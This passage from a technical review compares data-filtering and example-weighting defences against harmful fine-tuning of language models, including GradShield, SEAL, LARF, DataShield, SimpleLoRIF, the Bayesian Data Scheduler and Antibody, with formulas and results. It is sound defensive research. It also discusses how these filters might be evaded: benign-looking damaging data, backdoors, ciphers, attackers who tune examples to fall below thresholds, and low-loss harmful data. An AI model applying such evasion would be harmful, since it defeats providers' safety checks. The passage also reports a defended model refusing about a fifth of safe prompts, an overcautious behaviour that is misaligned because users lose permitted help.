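2. If it fails, the provider scores every example and fits the scores in two ways, with a single bell curve and with a mixture of two.
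3. If the mixture fits much better, the threshold goes at the top of the lower group. Otherwise, it goes two standard deviations above the mean.
4. The provider retrains the original model on the examples below the threshold, then tests its safety and its performance on the customer's task. If the model is still unsafe, the provider fits the remaining scores again and lowers the threshold. If it is safe but does the task badly, the provider raises the threshold.
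5. Each attempt narrows the range of possible thresholds, as in a binary search. If no model passes both tests within a set number of attempts, the provider refuses the job.

The first step is commercially attractive because GradShield, unlike a content filter, removes nothing from an honest customer's data if the model trained on the unfiltered data is safe. Customers whose data fails the test wait longer, because scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training and each new threshold needs another full run.

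### How well GradShield works

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of summarising conversations and 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 4% before fine-tuning and 98% afterwards without a defence. GradShield reduced it to 1% after a single search, and the model's summaries were as good as those of the undefended model.

Llama Guard did almost as well on this openly harmful data, at 7%. The difference was much larger on 100 examples in the style of those Qi and colleagues wrote without explicitly harmful content. Averaged over five runs, the rate was 75% with no defence, 53% with Llama Guard, 29% with OpenAI's moderation tool and 1% with GradShield.

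Results were similar on four other customer tasks (0% to 5%) and three other models (0% or 1%). Compared with undefended training, accuracy was one to three percentage points lower on three of those tasks and four points higher on GSM8K. With a third, milder set of harmful data, the rate was 16% without a defence and 6% with GradShield. Adding 100 safe examples to the training data instead reduced it to 0%, but the same approach left the rate at 93% on the first set. Each rate comes from only 100 test prompts, and any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success, so differences of a few points mean little.

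The paper's summary gives an attack success rate consistently below 6%. This depends on how much of the data is harmful and on how many searches the provider is willing to run. With 1,000 examples in total, the rates were:

| Harmful share | No defence | After one search | After two searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
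| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

A provider following the full procedure would test each of these models. If one fulfilled 25% of harmful requests, the provider would search again or refuse the job rather than release it. The table is therefore stronger evidence against the threshold rule than against the defence as a whole, provided that the safety test is reliable.

### Learning the ranking

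GradShield estimates the effect of each example from a formula. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, instead learn a ranking by experiment, with an optimisation problem that has two levels:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell_{\theta^*(\omega)}\big(d_i^{\text{safe}}\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sigma_j(\omega)\,\ell_\theta(d_j)$$

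The inner problem, on the right, is to train the model on the customer's $N$ examples, each weighted by $\sigma_j(\omega)$. The outer problem is to choose the weights so that the resulting model fits the provider's $M$ safe examples as well as possible. SEAL uses the learned weights only to rank the customer's examples, then discards the lowest-ranked, usually 20%, and trains normally on the rest.

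Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every change of weights. SEAL instead trains two copies of the model alongside the ranking. One copy, $\theta$, learns from both the safe data and the customer's data, and the other, $\hat\theta$, learns only from the customer's. After each step, SEAL updates the ranking for the current example $d_j$:

$$\omega \leftarrow \omega - \alpha\,\big(\ell_\theta(d_j) - \ell_{\hat\theta}(d_j)\big)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega)$$

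The step size is $\alpha$. If an example has a loss of 2.0 on $\theta$ and 0.5 on $\hat\theta$, learning the safe data has made it harder to fit. This suggests that the example conflicts with the safe data, so its rank falls. To save memory, the main experiments left out $\hat\theta$ and treated its loss as zero. A higher loss on $\theta$ alone then lowers the rank, which might also penalise harmless examples that are just difficult or unusual.

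Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a 50% win rate means no difference. On harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 69.3% when trained on the data SEAL kept, compared with 56.3% when trained on a random 80% of the data. For Merlinite-7B, another open-weight model, the rates were 61.5% and 50.0%. These rates are relative, and don't show how many harmful requests either model fulfilled. The 20% removal rate also suited this dataset, because it was close to the unsafe share.

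SEAL's advantage over random selection can disappear when the provider keeps less data. With only 20% of the examples, a random selection improved Merlinite's safety by 15.2 points over training on everything, while SEAL's selections improved it by 14.2 and 14.5 points. When the data was already benign, SEAL was no better than random selection on harmful prompts. It also failed in the main GradShield experiment, where the attack success rate was 98% with or without it.

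### Scores from activations

Two filters use activations, which need only a forward pass through the model, instead of gradients, which also need a backward pass. They look for examples whose activations resemble those of a model complying with a harmful request. Both start from harmful prompts paired with harmful answers and with refusals, whereas SAFT needs no labels to find its direction.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, call their method LARF. They first find the layer that matters most for refusals. They make each layer's weights 10% or 20% larger or smaller and count how many harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts the model then refuses. The number changes most at layer 13 in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and at layer 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. LARF records the activations $r(d)$ at that layer for each of the customer's examples, and compares them with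 the average activations for harmful answers and for refusals:

$$s(d) = \cos\big(r(d),\, \bar r_{\text{unsafe}}\big) - \cos\big(r(d),\, \bar r_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 highest-scoring Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 3.5% to 39.0%. Training on random examples raised the rate to 18.5%, and training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples lowered it to 0%.

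LARF's ranking is informative, but removing the examples it ranked highest from realistic customer data helped only modestly. For programming data, the attack success rate on three models was about four to six percentage points lower than after removing random examples. For maths data, it was less than one point lower on both Llama models.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, first examined what benign fine-tuning changes. Like Lee and colleagues, they found that the model could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that its tendency to comply had increased. They therefore calculate a compliance direction $v$, the average activation over harmful answers minus the average over refusals to the same 100 prompts. To choose the layer, they look for the one where complying and refusing answers are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. An example's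 score is then

$$c(d) = \big(\bar h(y) - \bar h(y_0)\big)\cdot v$$

Here $\bar h(y)$ is the average activation over the customer's answer and $\bar h(y_0)$ is the average over the answer the original model would have given. If the customer's answer lies further along the compliance direction than the original model's, training on it should push the model toward compliance. Generating an answer to every prompt would take too long, so DataShield replaces $\bar h(y_0)$ with the activation at the end of the prompt.

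Zhang and colleagues compared several filters by using each to remove 20% of 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, neither of which contains a deliberate attack. The attack success rates on DirectHarm4, another set of harmful requests, were as follows. "Two-sided gradient" is He and colleagues' method.

| Filter | Llama 3, Alpaca | Llama 3, Dolly | Llama 3.1, Alpaca | Llama 3.1, Dolly | Qwen2.5, Alpaca | Qwen2.5, Dolly |
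|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.8% | 12.8% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 79.0% | 61.8% | 80.5% | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| Two-sided gradient | 17.8% | 78.5% | 52.0% | 71.5% | 60.3% | 56.5% |
| SEAL | 16.3% | 66.8% | 42.5% | 53.8% | 43.8% | 55.3% |
| LARF | 15.0% | 62.5% | 39.5% | 50.3% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| DataShield | 14.3% | 60.0% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 26.8% | 51.3% |

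DataShield does best in every column, but the models trained on Dolly still fulfil about half of harmful requests. The comparison doesn't include removing the same number of examples at random, so some of the improvement may come from training on less data.

The problem seems to be removing a fixed 20% more than the ranking itself. Training on only the 1,000 Dolly examples that DataShield ranks as safest gave success rates of 2% to 10%, against 22% to 37% for 1,000 random ones. The damaging examples apparently extend well beyond the worst fifth of the dataset. A provider could remove more, but this would hurt some customers. DataShield gives its worst scores to open-ended questions and brainstorming, and its best to classification and extracting facts from a text, so a customer who wants a brainstorming assistant would lose the data they need.

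### Gradient scores for a million examples

Most of these experiments involve a few thousand examples. In October 2026, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, introduced SimpleLoRIF, which makes gradient scores cheap enough for far larger datasets. It computes gradients only for the last four blocks of the network, so the backward pass can stop early. For each layer in those blocks, it compresses the gradient to a matrix of 32 by 32 numbers, and then to two vectors $u$ and $v$ of 32 numbers each, whose product approximates the matrix. The similarity between two examples is

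$$s(d,d') = \sum_{l}\big(u_l(d)\cdot u_l(d')\big)\big(v_l(d)\cdot v_l(d')\big)$$

This equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients, but needs only 64 stored numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

The researchers applied this to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 training examples, using gradients from a small model, Qwen3 0.6B. The calculation took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and trained four other models on the rest. They then attacked the models with GCG, an automated jailbreak method that searches for text to add to each harmful prompt. Its success rates were:

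| Trained model | All data | Random removal | Language-model judge | Two-sided gradient | SimpleLoRIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's reduction of "up to 22%" is relative. On Qwen3 1.7B, the rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Scores on general knowledge, programming and maths mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. Gradients from such a small model also helped models from other families, which is encouraging because a provider could score data without computing gradients on its largest model.

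On Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell steadily to 30.3% as Reddy and colleagues increased the share of examples they removed to 20%, but rose to 39.0%, slightly worse than with no filter, when they removed 40%. One possible reason is that SimpleLoRIF compares examples only with unsafe answers, an approach that had misranked examples in He and colleagues' work. Tulu 3 includes two subsets meant to teach safe behaviour, and even the 20% filter removed about 40% of each, including some plain refusals. Removing 40% of all examples would presumably discard even more of this safety data.

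### What the scores can miss

GradShield treats its safety test as a gold standard, and excludes backdoors and attacks that hide harmful content in a cipher. This exclusion is serious because the provider filters examples only if the model fails the test. If a backdoored model passed the first test, as the one Qi and colleagues trained might well have done, the provider would release it without scoring any examples.

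The score also describes the original model, and an example's effect can change as training goes on. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had become harmful in general after training on insecure code (emergent misalignment). They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs by how similar their gradients were to those of the models' harmful answers. In a misaligned Mistral model, an insecure program scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time. Before that training, the figure was 43.1%, slightly worse than guessing. For Qwen, it was 60.4% after training and 55.2% before. A filter that used this score on the original model would have barely separated the insecure programs from the secure ones.

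Scoring examples later in training can fail if the model has already learned from harmful data. When Hu and colleagues computed GradShield's scores with such models, the scores no longer separated harmful examples from benign ones, and models trained on the filtered data became highly harmful. A provider that lets customers resume training from an earlier fine-tuned model would therefore need to check that model first.

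Scoring examples one at a time can also underestimate their harm. If ten harmful examples are enough to make a model unsafe and the customer uploads 100, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each is nearly harmless by the strict definition. GradShield avoids this by scoring each example on the original model, where it still has its full effect. But it still underestimates examples that do little damage separately and a lot together, because its approximation leaves out interactions between training steps.

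The GradShield paper tests one attack on the score itself, in which every harmful answer starts with the same new opening, chosen to distort the comparison between "I" and "Sure". The attack success rate was 100% without a defence and 7% with GradShield, so the score depends on more than the first word of the training answer. But the change was fixed in advance, and the paper does not test an attacker who computes the scores and keeps only harmful examples that fall below the threshold. Such an attacker would need the provider's model or a good enough substitute. Substitutes may work to some extent, since the benign examples that He and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also did unusual damage to Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

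## Learning a weight for every example during training

The filters described so far either keep or delete each example. Even SEAL, which learns a weight for every example, uses the weights only to choose what to discard. Hu and colleagues, who also ran the SST2 experiments, presented the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) at NeurIPS in 2025. BDS keeps every example and applies the weights during training. An example that conflicts with the provider's safe answers gets a lower weight, so it changes the model less. The provider needs an alignment dataset but no harmful answers, and the method adds little training time.

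### Safety as an unknown quantity

BDS assigns each customer example $d_i$ a safety score $w_i$, which a function $\sigma$ converts into the example's training weight. The provider has no labels for these scores, so it must infer them from the customer's dataset $C$ and the alignment dataset $A$. The approach draws on *A Bayesian Approach to Data Point Selection*, which selects training data to improve a model's performance on a chosen task.

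Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each possible value is before any data comes in. It combines this with the data to get a posterior, which describes how plausible each value is afterwards. BDS uses a joint posterior for the model's parameters $\theta$ and the numbers $w$:

$$p(\theta, w \mid C, A) \;\propto\; \frac{p(A \mid \theta)\; p(C \mid \theta, w)\; p(\theta, w)}{p(C \mid w)}$$

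The factor $p(A \mid \theta)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the safe answers. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability, so this factor equals $\exp(-\sum_j \ell_\theta(d_j^{\text{safe}}))$. It is largest for models that refuse harmful requests the way the alignment dataset teaches.

The factor $p(C \mid \theta, w)$ does the same for the customer's answers, except that it multiplies each answer's loss by its weight $\sigma(w_i)$. An answer with probability 0.01 under the model contributes a factor of 0.01 at weight 1 but about 0.63 at weight 0.1. The penalty for making a low-weight answer improbable is therefore small.

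On its own, this would reward setting every weight to zero. Dividing by $p(C \mid w)$, the probability of the customer's data averaged over all possible models, offsets that reward. The average is too expensive to compute, so Hu and colleagues replace it with the value for a single model $\hat\theta$, which fits the weighted customer data as well as possible and ignores safety. Taking logarithms then gives

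$$\log p = -\sum_{j}\ell_\theta(d_j^{\text{safe}}) - \sum_{i}\sigma(w_i)\big[\ell_\theta(d_i) - \ell_{\hat\theta}(d_i)\big] + \log p(\theta,w) + \text{constant}$$

The square brackets contain the same loss gap that SEAL uses. An example with a loss of 3.0 on $\theta$ and 2.8 on $\hat\theta$ is hard to learn with or without the safe data, while one with losses of 3.0 and 0.1 probably conflicts with the safe data.

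BDS then sets the loss on $\hat\theta$ to zero, on the grounds that a model trained only to fit the customer's data would fit it almost perfectly. SEAL's main experiments and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) use the same shortcut. With this shortcut, the two examples above look equally suspicious because each has a loss of 3.0 on $\theta$.

### Updating the model and the weights in turn

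BDS searches for plausible values of $\theta$ and $w$ with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to ordinary gradient steps. At each step, it draws a batch from each dataset and updates the model:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\sum_j \ell_\theta(d_j^{\text{safe}}) + \sum_i \sigma(w_i)\,\ell_\theta(d_i)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

It then updates the weights, using the losses of the new model:

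$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\sum_k \sigma(w_k)\,\ell_\theta(d_k) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. BDS estimates the sums from the batches and scales them up to the size of each dataset. These formulas leave out the prior, which for $\theta$ amounts to weight decay, a slight pull of every parameter towards zero. After the last step, the customer gets the model with the current $\theta$, without further repair or retraining.

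The noise is added so that, under certain conditions, a long enough run produces values in proportion to their posterior probability instead of settling on a single best answer. But the proof that Hu and colleagues cite requires a step size that shrinks with the fourth power of the number of values being learned. For a million values that factor is $10^{-24}$, while the experiments use a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for the model and a larger one for the weights. The proof therefore gives little reason to expect this behaviour in the experiments, and BDS is best judged as a practical method of weighted training with a Bayesian motivation.

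### Why the weights have to compete

The choice of $\sigma$ turns out to matter a great deal. The simplest option is the identity, $\sigma(w_i) = w_i$. Ignoring the noise and constant factors, each update then changes $w_i$ by

$$-\ell_\theta(d_i)$$

The loss is positive for every example the model has not learned perfectly, so every weight falls. Harmful examples may fall faster, but benign ones fall too. A sigmoid, $\sigma(w_i) = 1/(1+e^{-w_i})$, keeps the weight between 0 and 1 but has the same problem, because the change is

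$$-\sigma(w_i)\big(1-\sigma(w_i)\big)\,\ell_\theta(d_i)$$

This is also negative whenever the loss is positive. Dropping $\hat\theta$ causes part of the problem, because with the full loss gap, a benign example that both models fit equally well would keep its weight.

BDS avoids this with a softmax, which makes the weights of all $N$ customer examples add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{w_k}}$$

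Raising $w_i$ now raises $s_i$ and lowers all the other weights. The derivative of $s_i$ with respect to $w_i$ is $s_i(1-s_i)$, and the derivative of any other weight $s_k$ is $-s_k s_i$. The derivative of the weighted loss is therefore

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\sum_k s_k \ell_k = s_i(1-s_i)\ell_i - \sum_{k\neq i}s_k s_i\ell_k = s_i\Big(\ell_i - \sum_k s_k\ell_k\Big)$$

BDS moves against this derivative, so $w_i$ changes by $-s_i(\ell_i - \bar\ell)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the weighted mean loss. An example's weight rises if its loss is below the mean and falls if its loss is above it.

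Take three examples with losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 3.0, and start with equal weights of one third. The weighted mean is 1.37. The change for the example with loss 0.5 is $-\tfrac{1}{3}(0.5-1.37)$, or 0.29. The table compares this with the other two functions, taking $w_i = 0$ for the sigmoid:

| Loss | Change with identity | Change with sigmoid | Change with softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
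| 0.6 | −0.60 | −0.15 | +0.26 |
| 3.0 | −3.00 | −0.75 | −0.54 |

If BDS applied the softmax changes in full, the three weights would go from 33% each to about 42%, 40% and 18%. Real steps are much smaller, but they accumulate over thousands of updates.

The method depends on harmful examples having higher losses than benign ones. The alignment data is supposed to ensure this by teaching the model to give safe answers to harmful prompts while it learns from the customer's data, so that harmful answers to similar prompts stay improbable. Weighting then reinforces the difference, because an example that gains weight has more influence on the model, so its loss tends to fall and it gains still more weight.

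In an experiment with 10% harmful data, softmax gave a harmful score of 1.2, against 16.7 for the sigmoid and 16.5 for the identity. Accuracy on SST2 was 93.7% with softmax, 92.2% with the sigmoid and 0% with the identity. Hu and colleagues attribute the 0% to discarding all of the customer's data, and the base model also scores 0% on SST2 before any training, because it doesn't answer in the required form. But discarding everything should also have produced a very safe model, and the identity's harmful score was 16.5. Another possible explanation is that identity weights can fall below zero, which trains the model away from the customer's examples.

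### Soft weights or removal

Hu and colleagues favour weighting examples over removing them, partly because a filter needs a cutoff, which is hard to choose without knowing how much of the data is harmful. BDS compares each loss with the mean of the dataset, so the provider doesn't have to choose a cutoff.

The other reason is that mistakes matter less. A filter permanently removes any benign example it misclassifies, whereas BDS leaves that example some influence, and its weight can recover if its loss later falls below the mean. This helps with examples that are hard to classify, such as a medical question about overdoses.

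The drawback is that harmful examples keep some influence too. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026), which learns example weights in another way, reports an average weight of 0.77 for 500 harmful examples and 1.01 for safe ones. Those 500 examples therefore count about as much in the training update as 385 at full weight. A filter that removed most of them would reduce their influence far more, but it might also remove useful data.

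Softmax weights are also limited because they always add up to 1, so lowering some means raising others. If all of the customer's data is harmful, BDS can only shift weight from one harmful example to another, and the protection has to come from the alignment data.

The experiments don't show whether the soft weights themselves make BDS effective. Testing this would require comparing BDS with a version that uses the same losses but deletes the lowest-weighted examples. Hu and colleagues instead compare BDS with a language-model judge and SAFT, which score the data in quite different ways, and with DSIR, which resamples the customer's data to match the alignment dataset.

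DSIR had a harmful score of 56.1 on SST2, worse than the 33.7 for undefended training. The prompts in an alignment dataset are harmful requests, so selecting text that resembles the dataset may favour harmful examples. BDS avoids this because it measures how well a safety-trained model predicts an answer. A harmful answer can have a high loss even when it shares most of its wording with a refusal.

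### A network that assigns the weights

The basic version of BDS stores a separate weight $w_i$ for each example, so the weights can't be reused for the next customer, who uploads different examples. Hu and colleagues therefore also trained a small neural network to predict $w_i$ from the example's text.

They used a language model with 125 million parameters, which is tiny compared with the 7-billion-parameter model it helps to train. The network averages its activations over the whole example into 768 numbers, and a final layer turns these into $w_i$. During training, the update for $w$ becomes an update for the network's own parameters $\phi$:

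$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla_\phi \sum_i \sigma\big(\mathcal{N}_\phi(d_i)\big)\,\ell_\theta(d_i) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_\phi(d_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$. The provider trains the customer's model and the network together, as before, but can then compute weights for new examples by running the network on them once, without retraining it.

On SST2, this version was as accurate as individually learned weights, but its harmful score was 1.7 rather than 1.2. When the researchers applied the trained network to new SST2 data, the harmful score was 2.5. On AGNews, a news-sorting task the network had not been trained on, the harmful score was 2.8 and the accuracy was 89.2%, so what the network learned wasn't specific to SST2's film reviews.

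When the network is reused, however, the weights it assigns no longer depend on how well the current model fits each new example, as they did in the original method. The network becomes a content classifier that gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels. An attacker with a copy could privately check how it scores each example, as with a guard model.

### Results on the original tests

The main experiments used 1,000 customer examples, 1,000 alignment examples and individually learned weights. The table below shows the results with 10% harmful data. The first four rows use Llama-2-7B, and the last two use SST2 with other models.

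| Task or model | HS, undefended | HS, Booster | HS, BDS | Task score, undefended | Task score, BDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 33.7 | 8.3 | 1.2 | 93.1 | 93.7 |
| AGNews | 30.7 | 7.1 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K | 14.8 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 40.7 | 36.7 | 2.3 | 45.7 | 48.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 64.3 | 11.2 | 1.3 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 25.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 94.8 | 94.7 |

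BDS has the lowest harmful score in every row and barely reduces performance on the customer's task. AlpacaEval, where Booster barely helped, is especially informative because its open-ended instructions and long answers vary much more than film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative".

BDS also stayed effective as the harmful share grew. Between 30% and 90% harmful data, its score stayed between 1.2 and 1.6, while Booster's rose from 40.6 to more than 75. When all the data was harmful, BDS scored 1.8, but the researchers used 5,000 alignment examples instead of 1,000 in that test to make the defence more stable. That change is consistent with the point that softmax weights can't help much when there is no benign data to give more weight to.

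The size of the customer's dataset made little difference either. With 10,000 examples, 30% of them harmful, the harmful score was 1.3 for BDS and 77.2 for Booster. In that test, the customer's 3,000 harmful examples outnumbered the 1,000 alignment examples. In another test with the usual 1,000 customer examples and only 100 alignment examples, BDS still had a harmful score of 1.7.

Even when none of the customer's data was harmful, accuracy on SST2 was 93.8% with BDS but only 81.5% without a defence. The undefended model went through safety training before it learned the customer's task, while BDS trained on both kinds of data together. Hu and colleagues suggest that the separate safety training left the model less able to learn anything new. If so, part of BDS's advantage in accuracy comes from the order of training rather than from weighting examples.

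A defence can also get a low harmful score by refusing too much. The researchers checked for this with XSTest, which contains safe prompts that sound dangerous as well as unsafe ones. The BDS-trained model fully refused 21.2% of the safe prompts and partially refused another 2.4%. For example, it refused to explain how to poison a character in a video game. It also answered 11.0% of the unsafe prompts, but some of those answers were harmless, such as one that rejected the racist premise of a question.

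Refusing a fifth of safe prompts would annoy many customers. Hu and colleagues attribute the refusals to the base model's limited understanding of language, but they don't report the same test for models trained without a defence or with any other defence. Repeated training on refusals could just as plausibly have made the model overcautious.

### What the alignment data contributes

The experiments that remove parts of BDS suggest that the alignment data does more of the work than the weights:

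| Version of BDS | Harmful share | Harmful score | Accuracy on SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10% | 1.2 | 93.7% |
| Without the alignment dataset | 10% | 77.9 | 94.3% |
| Complete | 30% | 1.2 | 93.3% |
| Without the alignment dataset | 30% | 78.1 | 93.8% |
| Without weights | 30% | 11.2 | 93.7% |

Without the alignment dataset, harmful answers no longer have consistently higher losses, so BDS gives them the wrong weights. But 77.9 is also far worse than the 33.7 for undefended training with the same share of harmful data, probably because the undefended model had already been through safety training, while BDS relies on the alignment dataset to provide it during fine-tuning. If so, removing the dataset takes away both the guide for the weights and the model's only safety training, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

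The version without weights simply mixes the alignment data with the customer's. Its harmful score of 11.2 is already low, given that undefended training scored 61.7 with only 20% harmful data. Mixing therefore accounts for most of the improvement in points, but adding the weights removes about nine tenths of the remaining score. A provider might consider 11.2 too high to release the model, so the defence could well be good enough only with the weights.

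Hu and colleagues also tested different priors for $w$. Replacing their default flat prior, which favours no value over any other, with a bell curve raised the harmful score from 1.2 to between 20.1 and 21.8, even when the curve was very wide. They argue that such a prior imposes assumptions about the data that may be wrong. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the score of 11.2 for plain mixing. A prior that pulls every $w_i$ towards the same value should at worst make the weights equal, which is what mixing does, and the share of harmful data in these runs was only a third as large. Something else probably changed in those runs, so the result mostly shows that BDS can be fragile.

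The test of starting values is easier to interpret. The researchers started every $w_i$ at the same number, which they varied from 0.001 to 10, and got harmful scores between 1.1 and 1.5. They conclude that BDS is insensitive to this setting. This must be true with a flat prior, because adding the same number to every $w_i$ leaves the softmax weights unchanged. The test is more useful as a measure of random variation, which seems to be a few tenths of a point.

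### Later tests on newer models

In October 2026, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (not the DataShield researchers) compared BDS with their own defence in *SLDR*, which repairs a model after fine-tuning. They used the same training settings as Hu and colleagues, but tested newer models that their developers had already safety-trained and used a different classifier to judge the answers.

| Setting | Undefended HS | BDS HS |
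|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 10% harmful | 11.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 100% harmful | 36.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3, 10% harmful | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 10% harmful | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral, 10% harmful | 49.4 | 8.6 |

These results broadly confirm the original ones, and they are fairly credible because the researchers had no incentive to make BDS look good. For the first row, four runs with different random seeds gave scores from 1.6 to 2.4. Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 before fine-tuning, so BDS preserved nearly all of the model's original safety on this test. Accuracy on SST2 was 91.6% with BDS, versus 92.4% without a defence. On a programming task, BDS reduced the harmful score from 11.8 to 3.0 and had higher accuracy than the undefended model.

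The gains were much smaller on harmful requests from other sources. For Llama 3.1, the score fell from 15.8 to 10.3 on DirectHarm4, from 12.5 to 11.0 on HarmBench, and from 11.0 to 8.3 on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues collected. The requests in the main test and the alignment data both come from BeaverTails. BDS may therefore teach a model to refuse BeaverTails-style requests in particular, and the scores near 1 probably overstate how safe the model is in general.

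Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. With BDS, the harmful score was 47.7 and accuracy dropped to 88.4%. They don't report an undefended score, so it is unclear how much BDS helped, but the model was still too harmful to release. Full fine-tuning may let the model learn the harmful answers before BDS has lowered those examples' weights enough. The learning rate may also have been unsuitable, since it was chosen for LoRA.

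### What "adaptive" means here

Hu and colleagues call BDS an adaptive defence because its weights depend on the particular dataset, so the provider doesn't have to predict the attack or guess the share of harmful data. The results on datasets with 5% to 90% harmful data support this. Being adaptive in this sense doesn't establish that BDS can withstand an adaptive attacker.

The researchers did test attacks that differ from their alignment data. When the harmful examples came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to elicit offensive text, BDS scored 1.5 with 10% harmful data and 1.9 with 30%. With examples from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, it scored 0.8 and 0.9. Booster scored between 18.2 and 28.4 on the same data. When every training example included a prompt meant to give the model a new identity, BDS scored between 1.5 and 1.7 with 10% to 80% harmful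 data.

All of these are static attacks, since nobody chose the examples with BDS in mind. The researchers also count their test on clean SST2 data as a benign attack, meaning one that weakens safety with harmless data. But undefended training on that data gave a harmful score of only 1.3, so there was almost nothing to defend against. BDS has not been tested on harmless-looking data like that of He and colleagues, who selected examples because they damage safety.

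The update rule suggests that BDS might fail on harmful examples with low loss, although no experiment has tested this directly. The rule uses only an example's loss, so a harmful example with a loss below the weighted mean would gain weight. It would then influence the model more, its loss would probably fall further, and the reinforcement that normally favours benign data would favour the harmful example.

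Whether an example falls below the mean also depends on the rest of the dataset. A harmful example with a loss of 1.0 would lose weight among benign examples with losses near 0.1, but gain weight among benign examples with losses near 2.0. The SST2 tests favour BDS in this respect because a one-word verdict on a film review is very easy to learn. Results are mixed on tests with longer answers. BDS did very well on AlpacaEval in the original experiments, but in the later tests it lowered the harmful score there only from 4.7 to 4.0.

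The alignment data would limit the damage. If the weights stopped distinguishing harmful examples from benign ones, BDS would be little more than plain mixing, which scored 11.2 with 30% harmful data. If the harmful examples gained weight, the result could be worse.

The opposite problem is that benign examples with a high loss are given less weight. Suppose a law firm uploads 950 short, routine answers and 50 long analyses of unusual cases. The routine answers would soon have low losses and gain weight, while the analyses would lose it. The model would then learn less from the analyses, which may matter most to the firm. Average accuracy might not reveal this, because most test questions would also be routine.

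## Weighting each batch by a harmfulness score computed on the spot

BDS stores a number for every example and adjusts it over thousands of steps. A provider can instead calculate an example's weight afresh each time the example comes up in training. Antibody, which Nguyen and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, does this using the model being trained. It gives an example little weight if the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the customer's answer. Another defence, adaptive regularisation (A-Reg), uses a separate classifier's score to decide how strongly to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

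### Comparing the answer with a refusal

For each example in a batch, Antibody calculates a score $r$ and turns the scores into weights with a softmax:

$$r_\theta(x_i,y_i) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the customer's answer and $y_r$ is a stock refusal, which the provider picks at random from a set of 100. The score is positive if the model assigns a higher probability to the customer's answer than to the refusal, and negative if it assigns a lower one. The temperature $\tau$, which is 1 in the experiments, controls how much the weights differ. Antibody then multiplies each example's gradient by $w_i$ instead of $1/B$. Unlike SEAL, it needs no cutoff and no separate ranking model for each customer.

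Suppose a batch has four examples with scores 2, 2, 1 and −3. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which add up to 17.55, so the weights are about 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.003. Without a defence, each example would have a weight of 0.25, so the last example has lost almost 99% of its influence. The third has also lost some, although it may be harmless and just harder to predict.

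The weights depend only on the differences between scores in the same batch. Four examples that all scored −3 would each get a weight of 0.25, as in undefended training. As with BDS, the weights therefore can't help much when all of the data is harmful.

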